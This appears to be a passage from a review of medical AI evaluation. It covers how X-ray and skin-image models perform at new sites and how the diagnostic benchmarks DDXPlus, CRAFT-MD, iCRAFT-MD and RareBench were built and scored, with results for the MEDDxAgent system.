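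Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For the better network, the average c-statistic over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. Over the ten findings they could score in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The rise probably reflects more accurate labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports.

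The models ranked X-rays well but still needed adjustment before they could be used. A model needs a threshold to give a yes or no, and the researchers kept the thresholds they had chosen on NIH data. At NIH, the better network flagged 42% of the X-rays that showed edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, it flagged 1 of 121 such X-rays, although it still ranked them well above the others. A ranked list has no threshold, so it avoids this failure, but a system that raises alerts for rare diseases needs one and can fail in the same way.

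Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could alert doctors to individual errors. Adding information from the maps to the model's confidence raised the c-statistic for detecting errors by at most 0.011. For one network, maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. Saliency maps can help researchers find a shortcut across a whole dataset, as they did for COVID-19, but these results give little reason to trust them for a single patient.

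The second study had much worse results. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) trained a conventional network to detect tuberculosis. Its c-statistic was 0.999 on 1,800 held-out images from its own dataset but 0.629 on each of two outside collections, 662 images from Shenzhen and 138 from Montgomery County in the United States. Suspecting that some images appeared in more than one dataset, the researchers removed every possible duplicate and retrained the network. The outside scores rose to 0.733 and 0.678, still far below the score on its own dataset.

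They also tested image-and-text models, which learn from images paired with captions. The user writes one sentence describing tuberculosis and another describing its absence, and the model scores which fits the X-ray better. These models can be used without training on local cases. MedSigLIP, one of these models, scored 0.907 on the Shenzhen images and 0.976 on the Montgomery images, well above the conventional network. However, every patient without tuberculosis in both collections had a normal X-ray. The next table gives c-statistics for the same tuberculosis images against different comparison groups, using 200 tuberculosis images in the first two columns and 164 in the last three.

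| Model | Healthy (800) | Other illness (800) | No finding (2,051) | Pneumonia (210) | Lung tumor (73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.372 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.918 | 0.331 | 0.380 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.780 | 0.334 | 0.306 |

A figure below 0.5 means that the model usually gave patients with pneumonia or a tumor a higher tuberculosis score than patients who had tuberculosis. The models may be responding partly to abnormal lungs in general. These are the results in this section most relevant to differential diagnosis, because a doctor considering tuberculosis is usually also considering pneumonia. CheXficient's figures in the last three columns are not an external validation, because its developers used that collection in training.

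The scores also depended on wording. On one set of 1,800 images, CheXficient scored 0.835 with a pair of sentences phrased like a radiology report and 0.622 with a pair stating that tuberculosis was present or absent. Thresholds transferred poorly too. Akhtar and colleagues set each model's threshold to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one dataset, but the thresholds still caught 95% in only 4 of 16 tests on other data. Two of those four came from a general-purpose model that flagged nearly everyone.

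Newer chat-style models answer questions about an X-ray in words. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 345,000 judgments from three of them (MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B and LLaVA-Med 7B) on images from an American intensive-care population, an American outpatient population and a Spanish hospital. For the two main models, they found significant differences in 23 of 36 comparisons of false-alarm rates and 24 of 36 comparisons of miss rates. The two models agreed on only about a third of the significant differences, so a hospital can't predict how one model will behave from how another did. Yu and colleagues recommend that each hospital measure how well a model agrees with the hospital's own labels. When they tried this with 25 to 200 local labels, intervals that should have contained the observed count 95% of the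 time did so only 87% of the time, so even a local check can suggest more certainty than it should.

### Skin tone or disease mix?

Skin-image models still do worse on darker skin on average. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, reports a pooled difference in c-statistic of 0.07. It also found that models performed best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphones. According to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, developers still rely heavily on a few public archives, mainly HAM10000 and ISIC, which contain few images of dark skin.

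Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that the diseases missing from those archives matter more than the skin tones. They froze a network trained on skin-cancer images and fitted a simple classifier to its output for each new task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category, was 0.62 for sorting the kinds of lesion the network had learned from into eight classes. It was 0.21 for sorting 6,517 images of mostly everyday conditions, such as eczema and infections, into seven categories, against 0.14 for guessing. Two models that had learned from a broader range of skin images reached 0.34 and 0.36. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups on DDI was 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst group varied by model.

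The evidence that unfamiliar diseases cause a large drop in performance is good, but the comparison with skin tone is weak. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, so even if true accuracy were identical across the three groups, the best and worst scores would differ by about 0.10 by chance. The tasks also differed, since the skin-tone test had two possible answers and the disease test had seven.

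Other evidence also suggests that the mix of diseases affects how well these models perform on new data. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) tested an AI system on 2,500 cases that doctors had sent to Stanford dermatologists for remote advice. Kunwor and colleagues report that the system's errors were more closely related to the type of skin condition than to the patients' demographics. In a 2019 contest, the best program's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a dataset meant to reflect clinical variety, and diagnoses missing from its training data were especially difficult (*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*).

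Results for current image-and-text models conflict. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% and LLaVA-Med 9.8% on Fitzpatrick type VI skin, the worst group for both. *DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy for its own model across all six skin types. Both papers introduce a new model and compare it with rivals, so neither is an independent test. DermINO's result also comes from images in the Fitzpatrick17k collection, whose cancer labels Daneshjou and colleagues call unreliable because no biopsy confirms them. The Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned whether its results are repeatable.

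## How the respiratory, skin and rare-disease datasets were made

Researchers could explain much of the drop in X-ray and skin-image scores by how each dataset was made, such as which hospital supplied the sick patients or which moles doctors chose to biopsy. Written cases need the same scrutiny. Tests of differential diagnosis often use DDXPlus for respiratory complaints, iCRAFT-MD for skin diseases and RareBench for rare diseases, and Rose and colleagues combined all three into a single benchmark. Software generated the patients in DDXPlus, while question writers and clinicians wrote those in iCRAFT-MD. RareBench uses real patients, but its main task gives the model each patient as a list of standard terms.

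### DDXPlus: sampling the patient and the disease

Fansi Tchango and colleagues built DDXPlus from the knowledge base of Dialogue, the telemedicine company whose program ranked the possible causes of the 79-year-old woman's chest pain. The knowledge base covers 440 diseases and 802 findings (symptoms and items of medical history). The researchers kept the 49 diseases listed under cough, sore throat or breathing trouble, along with their 110 symptoms and 113 items of history.

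For each patient, the generator draws an age, a sex and a region, then a disease, then findings that go with the disease. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

P(patient) = P(age) × P(sex) × P(region) × P(disease | age, sex, region) × P(findings | disease, age, sex)

Age and sex follow New York State census figures from 2010 to 2015. The generator gives one patient in four a recent trip and picks the destination at random from 11 parts of the world, so a simulated patient is as likely to have returned from West Africa as from Europe. For everyone else, it records the region as "North America". The researchers note that real travel statistics would improve this step.

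The researchers then adjusted the real disease frequencies for use in the dataset. For most diseases, the knowledge base gives an incidence, the number of new cases per person per year. Incidence can exceed 100% because the average person may catch the same kind of infection twice in a year. With the original rates, more than half of the patients would have had an upper respiratory infection, viral sore throat or anemia, and the rarest diseases would hardly have appeared. So the researchers lowered every rate above 100% to 100% and raised every rate below 10% to 10%.

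For example, a hypothetical infection with an incidence of 200% is 20,000 times as common as a hypothetical rare disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 each year (0.01%). After the adjustment, the rates are 100% and 10%, so the infection is only 10 times as common.

This changes which answer is right. Suppose a symptom occurs in 1% of people with the infection and 50% of people with the rare disease.

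| | Infection | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Real yearly rate | 200% | 0.01% |
| Rate in the generator | 100% | 10% |
| Share with the symptom | 1% | 50% |
| Real cases with the symptom, per million people | 20,000 | 50 |
| Generated cases with the symptom, at the adjusted rates | 10,000 | 50,000 |

In a real clinic, a patient with this symptom is 400 times as likely to have the infection as the rare disease, but in the generated data the rare disease is 5 times as likely as the infection. A doctor who relied on the real rates would be wrong about most of the generated patients, and a system trained on DDXPlus would suspect the rare disease far too often in a clinic. The adjustment is still useful because a handful of patients is too few to train a system to recognize a disease or to measure its accuracy.

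For eight of the 49 diseases, including tuberculosis, Ebola and anemia, the knowledge base lacks some incidence figures, so the generator uses prevalence instead, the share of people who have the disease at a given time. If a disease lasts ten years, its prevalence is roughly ten times its yearly incidence. Fansi Tchango and colleagues list this substitution among the major limitations of their method.

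### DDXPlus: sampling the findings

Once a patient has a disease, the generator goes through the possible findings one at a time. It determines whether someone with influenza has a fever and then, independently, whether they have muscle pain. The exceptions are findings that depend on another finding, such as the location of a pain.

If fever and muscle pain each affect 60% of influenza patients and always occur together, then 60% of patients have both and 40% have neither. Drawing the two symptoms independently would instead give 36% with both, 16% with neither, and 48% with exactly one, which never occurs among the real patients in this example.

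People who are badly ill tend to have many symptoms, and people who are mildly ill tend to have few. In DDXPlus, the number of symptoms a patient has for a given disease varies mostly by chance. Patients have about 10 symptoms and 3 or 4 items of history on average, but the total ranges from 1 to 36. The dataset therefore probably captures little of the real variation in severity, which can change a system's accuracy on the same disease.

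Some details of the findings are also artificial. For graded findings such as pain intensity, the knowledge base holds only an average, so the generator picks any value within three points of it with equal probability. For findings with several possible values, such as what a pain feels like, the generator tries values from least to most likely and stops once it has accepted the maximum number, usually five. The researchers chose this order to make sure rare values appear. This may be why one of their sample patients, a 55-year-old woman with acid reflux, describes her pain as "haunting", "tugging" and "sickening" but not as burning.

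In interactive tests, each patient starts by reporting one yes-or-no finding that the researchers' software picked at random from the record. The finding can come from the patient's history, so the first thing a patient reports may be that she smokes.

### DDXPlus: the reference list and the discarded patients

The researchers get each patient's reference list from Dialogue's program, which works from the same knowledge base. They give the program all of the patient's findings at once and answer "no" to any further question. They discard the patient if the program has not produced a list after 30 exchanges or if the list leaves out the disease that the generator assigned.

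This rule removes the patients whose findings point least clearly to their disease. For every patient left in DDXPlus, an existing rule-based program lists the patient's disease as a possible diagnosis, although its list may contain 19 diseases or more.

The researchers then delete any disease outside the 49, an average of 1.8 per patient, and rescale the remaining scores to add up to 1. The results look like probabilities but don't match how common the diseases are. One sample patient is a 66-year-old woman in North America with a cough, fever, sore throat and muscle pain, who was recently in contact with someone with similar symptoms. She has an upper respiratory infection, which scores 20.8% on her list, but tuberculosis scores 12.1% and Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America, scores 5.7%. Fansi Tchango and colleagues explain that they built the dataset for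 acute care and biased it towards dangerous diseases. That is reasonable in an emergency clinic, but a system whose list would be sensible for a family doctor can lose points against the reference list.

The program has some clinical backing. Doctors reviewed its knowledge base, and Dialogue tested the program on real patients in acute primary care. Dialogue compared the program's lists of possible diagnoses with those of clinicians who had not seen the history the program collected.

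### "Respiratory" in DDXPlus

DDXPlus covers 49 diseases that the knowledge base groups under cough, sore throat or breathing trouble, which is all they have in common. Papers often describe it as a dataset of respiratory diseases, but besides pneumonia and bronchitis it includes anemia, inguinal hernia, panic attacks, acid reflux, Ebola and pancreatic tumors. Patients need not have a respiratory symptom. One sample patient is a 47-year-old man with a sudden fast heart rhythm who reports head pain, palpitations and feeling faint, and has no cough, sore throat or trouble breathing.

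A DDXPlus score therefore does not measure performance on lung disease. The doctors who commented on the sample patients also noted that physicians have to consider many more diseases than the 49 in the dataset.

### What a high score on DDXPlus shows

Because the generator draws findings independently, a system can perform nearly as well as possible by giving each finding a weight for each disease and combining the weights, without recognizing how symptoms cluster or develop over time. This helps explain why small trained networks do so well. The system that named the true disease for 99.2% of test patients asked fewer than seven questions per patient on average and uncovered only about a third of the patient's symptoms and history.

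The system with the highest top-1 accuracy asked the 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung only five questions, all about her pain or other affected areas. It returned two diseases, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A doctor compared this interview with those of three other trained systems and judged it the worst, because it asked too few questions and gave an incomplete list of possible diseases. This comparison covered only one patient.

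In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built 800 test patients from DDXPlus records. They merged records to give each patient between one and four diseases, then added one or two unrelated complaints. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, recovered the exact set of diseases for 79% to 99% of patients, depending on how many diseases they had. Six language models from 2026 did much worse with the same complete records. On the 200 patients with a single disease, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned exactly that disease for 76%, GPT-5.6 for 30%, and the other four models for between 9% and 44%.

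These figures aren't top-1 accuracy. The models didn't know how many diseases each patient had, and they often named the right one but added wrong ones. Still, the gap suggests that a DDXPlus score depends heavily on whether a system has learned this particular generator. A logistic regression must learn its weights from solved cases, presumably generated in the same way, while the language models relied on general medical knowledge. DDXPlus alone can't show how much of the language models' shortfall comes from poor reasoning and how much from odd patients.

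A high score on DDXPlus from a language model that never trained on it shows that the model's knowledge of which findings go with which diseases broadly agrees with a knowledge base that doctors have reviewed. This is useful, but the score doesn't show how the model handles a mild or confusing case, or how readily it should suspect a rare disease.

### CRAFT-MD: does accuracy survive a conversation?

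The skin cases come from *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether models that do well on exam questions can also diagnose by talking to a patient. In its method, CRAFT-MD, one language model plays the patient. This model has the full vignette, answers one question at a time in everyday language, and is instructed not to invent symptoms. The model under test plays the doctor and asks questions until it is confident in a diagnosis.

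The researchers used 2,000 vignettes. Of these, 1,800 came from a set of 14,369 US medical licensing questions, which they filtered to keep those that asked for a diagnosis. Another 100 were skin cases from the website of *Clinical Advisor*, a publication for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Three dermatologists wrote the last 100 to resemble the website's cases but cover different conditions, and one of the three wrote 80.

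Each model diagnosed the cases from four kinds of information: the full vignette, a conversation, the patient's opening statement alone, and a paragraph another model wrote from the patient's answers in the conversation. Johri and colleagues ran every case five times, with and without four answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses with options, then without.

| Model | Full vignette | Conversation | Opening statement only | Conversation rewritten as a paragraph |
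|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 82.0 / 48.6 | 62.7 / 26.4 | 52.0 / 13.3 | 66.9 / 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 65.7 / 37.5 | 46.7 / 16.9 | 43.5 / 12.3 | 50.7 / 17.4 |
| Mistral-7B (version 2) | 63.7 / 22.2 | 42.6 / 6.6 | 44.8 / 5.6 | 51.3 / 5.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.5 / 16.9 | 31.9 / 6.6 | 30.4 / 6.5 | 33.5 / 8.1 |

All four models did worse in conversation than with the vignette, with or without options, and the pattern was similar in all 12 specialties. The published error bars are probably too narrow because they treat the five runs of each case as separate samples, but with 2,000 different cases, a 19-point drop is far too large to be chance.

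The last column shows that rewriting the patient's answers as a paragraph restored only 4 of the 19 points GPT-4 had lost when given answer options. The scattering of facts over many turns therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop, and the other 15 points probably reflect information that never came up or that lost precision in everyday language. Two dermatologists reviewed a sample of the skin conversations and judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations. It had collected enough for an expert to identify a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%.

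Some of the information may have been missing because of the test's design rather than a failure by the model. Some vignettes include examination findings and laboratory results, but the instructions told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history. A patient would not normally know examination results, so part of the drop comes from removing them.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In the tests by Kesmen and colleagues, all six 2026 models matched the patients' diseases less well when they had to ask questions. On the 200 DDXPlus patients with one disease, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 76% to 22%, although GPT-5.6 fell only from 30% to 27%.

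### How CRAFT-MD marks an answer

CRAFT-MD asks for one diagnosis, and its free-text grading gives no marks to an answer that names several, so a differential diagnosis would score zero. GPT-4 grades the answers. It accepts an answer that is broader than the answer key but rejects one that is more specific, because the vignette may not support the extra detail. For example, it accepts "lymphoma" when the key is Hodgkin's lymphoma, but not the reverse. Its grades agreed with the dermatologists' judgment 93% of the time.

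Dermatologists found that some of the public vignettes fit more than one disease without the four answer choices, which makes the answer key less reliable for free-text answers. They also said that they would need a picture to be certain about many of the public cases. They answered 86% of the skin cases correctly with the choices and 87% without. A model that scored well above 87% in free text might be better at diagnosis than they were, but it might also have seen the questions before.

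Johri and colleagues checked for contamination by giving GPT-4 the first half of each vignette and asking it to write the second half. GPT-4 produced no near-exact copies. Such a copy would be good evidence that a model had memorized the text, but nobody knows how many memorized texts the check misses.

### iCRAFT-MD: 140 skin cases

iCRAFT-MD is a smaller set. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, took 140 dermatology vignettes from an earlier version of CRAFT-MD, 100 from the online question bank and 40 that clinicians had written. They turned each one into an interactive test in which the system also sees a question and four possible answers from the start.

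A language model plays the patient here too, but Li and colleagues first split the record into single facts, and the model replies by selecting the facts that fit the question. In their checks with GPT-3.5 as the patient, 89% of the statements in its replies agreed with the record, compared with 56% when the model answered from the record in its own way. So the design of the simulated patient can have a large effect on what the system under test finds out.

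Li and colleagues also tested models without conversation, giving them different amounts of information. These are the percentages of the 140 skin cases that two models got right. Guessing would give 25%.

| Information given | Llama-3-70B (2024) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, question and options | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Age, sex, main complaint, question and options | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| Question and options only | 52.9 | 29.3 |

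The two models tied on the full records, but Llama-3-70B got more than half of the cases right without any patient information. It may have learned patterns in how question writers choose wrong answers, or its training data may have included some of the questions, since 100 of them came from a public website. A score of 82% on these cases therefore greatly overstates how much it could work out from a patient's findings.

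When Li and colleagues let the models ask questions, Llama-3-70B scored 62.1%, hardly more than without asking, and GPT-3.5 dropped to 45.0%. Llama-3-70B rose to 72.1% and GPT-3.5 to 59.3% after the researchers added a step in which the model rated its confidence and explained the rating before deciding whether to answer.

The set is also small. For a system that gets 70% of 140 cases right, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way. The obvious way to check for contamination is to test on the 40 clinician-written cases alone, but at the same accuracy that widens the interval to about 14 points either way. Newer models may also have seen those cases, because Li and colleagues put their benchmark online in 2024.

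Rose and colleagues describe iCRAFT-MD as including 394 skin diseases, but its 140 cases have one correct answer each, so it can test at most 140. The larger figure probably counts all the diseases in the answer options, since 140 questions with four options each give up to 560 disease names, many of them repeated. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) confirms that every case has four options, and classes all 140 as questions that ask directly for a diagnosis, compared with 129 of the 1,272 general exam cases in the same benchmark.

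Other researchers use the 140 cases as an external test. *GraphMed-LT* (2025) describes a model trained on interactive exam questions and uses iCRAFT-MD to check whether the model generalizes to realistic conversations with patients. The cases come from a different source than the training cases and concentrate on one specialty, but they have the same structure, with a short record, a simulated patient and a multiple-choice question. Success on them would therefore be weak evidence about real conversations.

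A good score on iCRAFT-MD would also be weak evidence that a model can diagnose skin disease in real patients, because the cases contain no pictures. One example case in Johri and colleagues' paper describes a sudden rash of vesicles (small blisters) that withstood light touch but broke under firmer pressure. Whoever wrote that had already looked at the skin, chosen the right word for the marks and thought to press on them. A patient at home might only write that she has spots. A high score therefore shows that a model can match a clinician's description of a rash to the right name, usually from a list that includes it.

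### RareBench: four tests under one name

RareBench consists of four tasks. All use records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, and the last one adds public cases.

| Task | Cases | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the text of a record into standard phenotype terms | 87 | 34 |
| 2. Recognize three specific rare diseases | 33 | 3 |
| 3. Choose from 77 rare and common diseases | 527 | 77 |
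| 4. Name the rare disease without a candidate list | 2,185 | 421 |

Task 2 covers amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the nerves that control movement), a rare blood disorder and a rare brain disease. The percentages Chen and colleagues report for this task are consistent with groups of 8, 7 and 18 patients, so one patient can change a result by 6 to 14 percentage points.

Task 3 is the only task that includes common diseases. It covers 13 rare diseases, in 60 patients, and 64 common diseases with similar symptoms, in 467 patients. It is therefore a better test than task 4 of whether a model confuses common illnesses with rare ones, but about one patient in nine has a rare disease, far more than in an ordinary clinic.

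Task 4 is RareBench's main diagnostic test, and about half of the Task 4 cases come from public collections. The meaning of a single RareBench result on differential diagnosis depends on which task it came from.

| Source of task 4 cases | Cases | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS, a registry of rare metabolic diseases | 624 | 63 |
| LIRICAL, cases gathered to test a phenotype-matching tool | 370 | 252 |
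| HMS, cases from a study of a diagnostic program | 88 | 39 |
| MME, test cases from a network that matches patients to find disease genes | 40 | 17 |
| All public cases | 1,122 | 362 |
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 1,063 | adds 59 |

One registry and one hospital supply 77% of the cases. LIRICAL covers 252 of the 421 diseases but supplies only 17% of the cases. If a system became 20 points more accurate on the RAMEDIS patients, its overall score would rise by 5.7 points, while the same improvement on LIRICAL would add 3.4 points, although LIRICAL covers four times as many diseases. Chen and colleagues report overall results for all 2,185 cases, so a model that is especially accurate on metabolic diseases will score higher than it would if each disease counted equally.

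### From a patient's record to a phenotype list

In task 4, the system receives a list of phenotypes and must name the ten most likely diseases. Such a list leaves out much of what a doctor would know. By contrast, Chen and colleagues print a task 1 record of a patient who developed shortness of breath, chest tightness and a swollen face about three months earlier, after physical effort. The record also includes that rest eased the breathlessness, that the swelling was worst around the eyes, and that the patient had no rash, joint pain, mouth ulcers or dry eyes.

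The instructions for task 1 tell the model to skip every symptom that the patient denies. The resulting list includes shortness of breath and facial swelling but omits that the patient had no rash or joint pain, which a doctor would use to rule out diseases. The list can also lose the order of events. When GPT-4 did the conversion, it sometimes shortened breathlessness after climbing three flights of stairs to "shortness of breath", and it missed several abnormal laboratory results, including a low potassium level.

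Producing the list is therefore a substantial part of the work. GPT-4 (November 2023) scored only 24.5% on task 1, on a measure that combines how many of the correct terms it found with how many of its terms were correct. In task 4, the system starts with the list already made. The people who write up cases for journals and registries also usually know the diagnosis, and may record the findings that fit it more carefully than those that don't.

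Chen and colleagues removed cases with an uncertain or imprecise diagnosis, and cases with fewer than three phenotypes. The second exclusion is understandable, since one or two findings could fit hundreds of diseases. But many people with rare diseases have only one or two findings when they first see a doctor. RareBench doesn't test how a system would handle them at that stage, when suspecting a rare disease could save years of searching for a diagnosis.

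Language models may have trained on the MME and LIRICAL cases, which are on public websites, or on the articles those cases came from. The hospital's own records are less likely to have been in the training data of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. A model that did much better on the public cases might have memorized them, but it might also be better at diagnosing metabolic diseases, so comparing the two groups couldn't prove contamination.

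A high score on task 4 would show that a model can identify the right rare disease from at least three recorded abnormalities when the patient is known to have a rare disease. This could help a specialist who already suspects one.

### Combining the three

RareBench was not built from DDXPlus, though Rose and colleagues' statement that it "expands DDXPlus with 421 rare diseases" could be read to mean otherwise. Chen and colleagues mention DDXPlus only as earlier work, and none of RareBench's patients come from it. Rose and colleagues used only three parts of RareBench (RAMEDIS, MME and the Beijing hospital's cases), chosen to represent Europe, Canada and China. This left out LIRICAL, the public source with the most diseases.

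Testing one system on all three datasets is still better than testing it on one, because a method that works only on generated patients will probably fail on at least one of the others. But the datasets differ in much more than the kind of disease. If a system scores 90% on DDXPlus and 50% on RareBench, the gap could come from the rarity of the diseases, the length of the candidate list, the loss of detail in phenotype lists, or DDXPlus's removal of patients whose disease a rule-based program missed. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would need common and rare diseases in the same format and from the same source, as in task 3 of RareBench.

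| Dataset | Origin | Format | Cases | Diseases | Answer key | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (2022) | Software that samples from a commercial knowledge base | Structured symptoms and history | About 1.3 million, of which about 130,000 for testing | 49 | The disease the generator assigned, plus a rule-based program's list | Patients whose findings don't fit the knowledge base |
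| CRAFT-MD (2025) | 1,800 licensing-exam questions, 100 website cases, 100 cases by dermatologists | Vignette or simulated conversation, with or without four options | 2,000 | Conditions from 12 specialties | The question writer's single diagnosis | Ranked lists, which score zero in free text |
| iCRAFT-MD (2024) | 100 question-bank cases, 40 cases by clinicians | Simulated conversation with four options | 140 | At most 140 | The question writer's single diagnosis | Skin that no clinician has yet described |
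| RareBench, task 4 (2024) | Four public collections and one Beijing hospital | Phenotype lists | 2,185 | 421 | The confirmed diagnosis on record | Patients with fewer than three findings or no rare disease |

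## One system tested on all three datasets

Researchers usually test a diagnosis system on a single dataset. Rose and colleagues tested the agent system MEDDxAgent on 100 patients from each of DDXPlus, iCRAFT-MD and RareBench. They used the same language models and methods on all three, so their results show whether a method that helps on one dataset also helps on the others.

When GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) received the full profile, showing it five similar solved cases raised its top-1 accuracy from 71% to 97% on DDXPlus and from 47% to 82% on RareBench, but lowered it from 68% to 60% on the skin cases in iCRAFT-MD. All the models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. But the differences between datasets come mostly from the data and the test design, which would affect newer models too.

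### Three datasets in one format

For each patient, the researchers stored what the system knows at the start, the full profile and a candidate list. The paper prints one patient's record from each dataset, and the three look very different.

The DDXPlus patient is a 39-year-old man with a middle-ear infection. The system starts with his age, sex and the fact that his nose is congested. His full profile is a list of fixed first-person sentences, such as "I have nasal congestion or a clear runny nose". In one of them, he reports that he is taking, or has recently taken, an antibiotic for an ear infection, which nearly reveals the diagnosis.

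The iCRAFT-MD patient is a 61-year-old man who has had lesions on his hands and arms for seven months. His profile is a clinician's write-up that includes the examination finding of pink, ring-shaped plaques with smooth raised borders. He has granuloma annulare, a usually harmless skin condition.

The RareBench patient's profile is a list of 11 standard terms, including hand tremor, slurred speech, a low level of a copper-carrying protein in the blood, and a ring of copper deposits in the eye. It doesn't include age, sex or a main complaint. The diagnosis is Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body.

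DDXPlus comes with a list of 49 diseases. The other two datasets had no such list and sometimes used several names for one disease, so the researchers had GPT-4o compile a list without duplicates from the patient records. This gave 394 diseases for iCRAFT-MD and 102 for the RareBench subset. The system must choose from the list and use its exact wording, which makes answers easy to mark.

The lists also change how hard each test is. Ten names picked at random from each list would include the right disease for 20% of DDXPlus patients, 10% of RareBench patients and 2.5% of iCRAFT-MD patients. The lists made RareBench easier than its original open-ended task and made iCRAFT-MD, which originally offered four answers per case, much harder. GPT-4o may also have had a small advantage because it generated two of the lists it was tested with.

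### How MEDDxAgent works

A coordinating program, itself run by a language model, keeps the patient's profile and the current list of diagnoses. In the standard setup, it goes through three steps in each round:

1. **Questions.** The coordinator sets goals for the conversation. One language model plays the doctor and asks up to five questions. Another plays the patient and answers from the full profile.
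2. **Search.** The system picks up to three keywords, searches PubMed or Wikipedia, and summarizes what it finds.
3. **Diagnosis.** A model receives the updated profile, the summary and the previous list. It may also receive five solved cases. It returns the ten most likely diseases in order.

The simulated patient answers "yes" if the profile records the finding, "no" if the profile explicitly records it as absent, and "I don't know" if the profile doesn't mention it. This makes questions less useful than they would be with a real patient. If the doctor asks the patient with Wilson's disease about a rash, the answer is "I don't know", because the profile lists only abnormalities. A real patient would usually say no, and the doctor could rule out some diseases.

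To find similar solved cases, the system turns each profile into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text. It then picks the five solved cases whose vectors are closest to the new patient's. The researchers scale every vector to length 1, so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by the angle between vectors:

squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine of the angle

They tried two programs for making the vectors, one trained on clinical text and one general-purpose, and the results were similar.

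### Results with the full profile

The researchers first tested the search and diagnosis steps separately, without any questions. The table gives GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy on 100 patients from each dataset when it was instructed to reason step by step.

| Solved cases shown | DDXPlus | iCRAFT-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 68% | 47% |
| Five fixed cases, the same for every patient | 72% | 64% | 57% |
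| Five retrieved cases, chosen for similarity | 97% | 60% | 82% |

Each score is based on 100 patients, so for a reader who has only the totals, two scores must differ by roughly 10 to 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gains of 26 points on DDXPlus and 35 on RareBench are well beyond that range, but the 8-point fall on iCRAFT-MD is below it. Results from the other models also suggest that retrieved examples made little difference to the skin cases. Without step-by-step instructions, adding the examples changed the five models' scores by −6, 0, +11, −6 and 0 points.

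Without solved cases, GPT-4o did almost as well on the skin cases as on DDXPlus, although the skin set had eight times as many diseases to choose from. Retrieved examples widened the gap from 3 points to 37. The top row gives little evidence that GPT-4o is far better at respiratory complaints than at skin disease, though a reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it is.

Searching medical literature barely helped. GPT-4o scored 69% on DDXPlus with or without a search, and 68% or 69% on iCRAFT-MD. On RareBench, it scored 45% with a PubMed search, but the paper lists its score without one as 39% in one table and 46% in three others. The search therefore either raised the score by 6 points or lowered it by 1, and both differences are within sampling error. One of the top-1 figures is probably a misprint, because the tables give the same top-5 accuracy (72%) and average rank (3.99)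 for GPT-4o.

### Why retrieved examples help so much on DDXPlus

Every model made a large gain on DDXPlus. These are top-1 scores on the same 100 patients, without step-by-step instructions. The UltraMedical models are language models with extra training on medical questions and conversations, and the number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | No solved cases | Five retrieved cases |
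|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 96% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 54% | 86% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 58% | 97% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45% | 97% |
| UltraMedical3.1-8B | 26% | 85% |

With retrieved examples, Llama3.1-8B scored one point higher than GPT-4o, a far stronger model, and 11 points higher than Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family. The examples probably supplied the answers, since they can't have taught a small model more medicine than a large one knows.

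The way DDXPlus was built makes it easy to diagnose a patient by copying the label of similar cases. The generator draws all patients with a given disease from the same probabilities, and every profile that includes a given finding describes it with the same sentence. The dataset has more than a million patients outside its test portion, an average of over 20,000 per disease. A new patient with croup will therefore closely resemble many solved cases of croup. If four of the five nearest cases are labeled "croup", a model can get the right answer by copying the most common label.

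A simple control would be to leave out the language model and copy the diagnosis of the nearest solved case. If that also scored around 97%, the language model would be adding almost nothing. Rose and colleagues don't report such a test.

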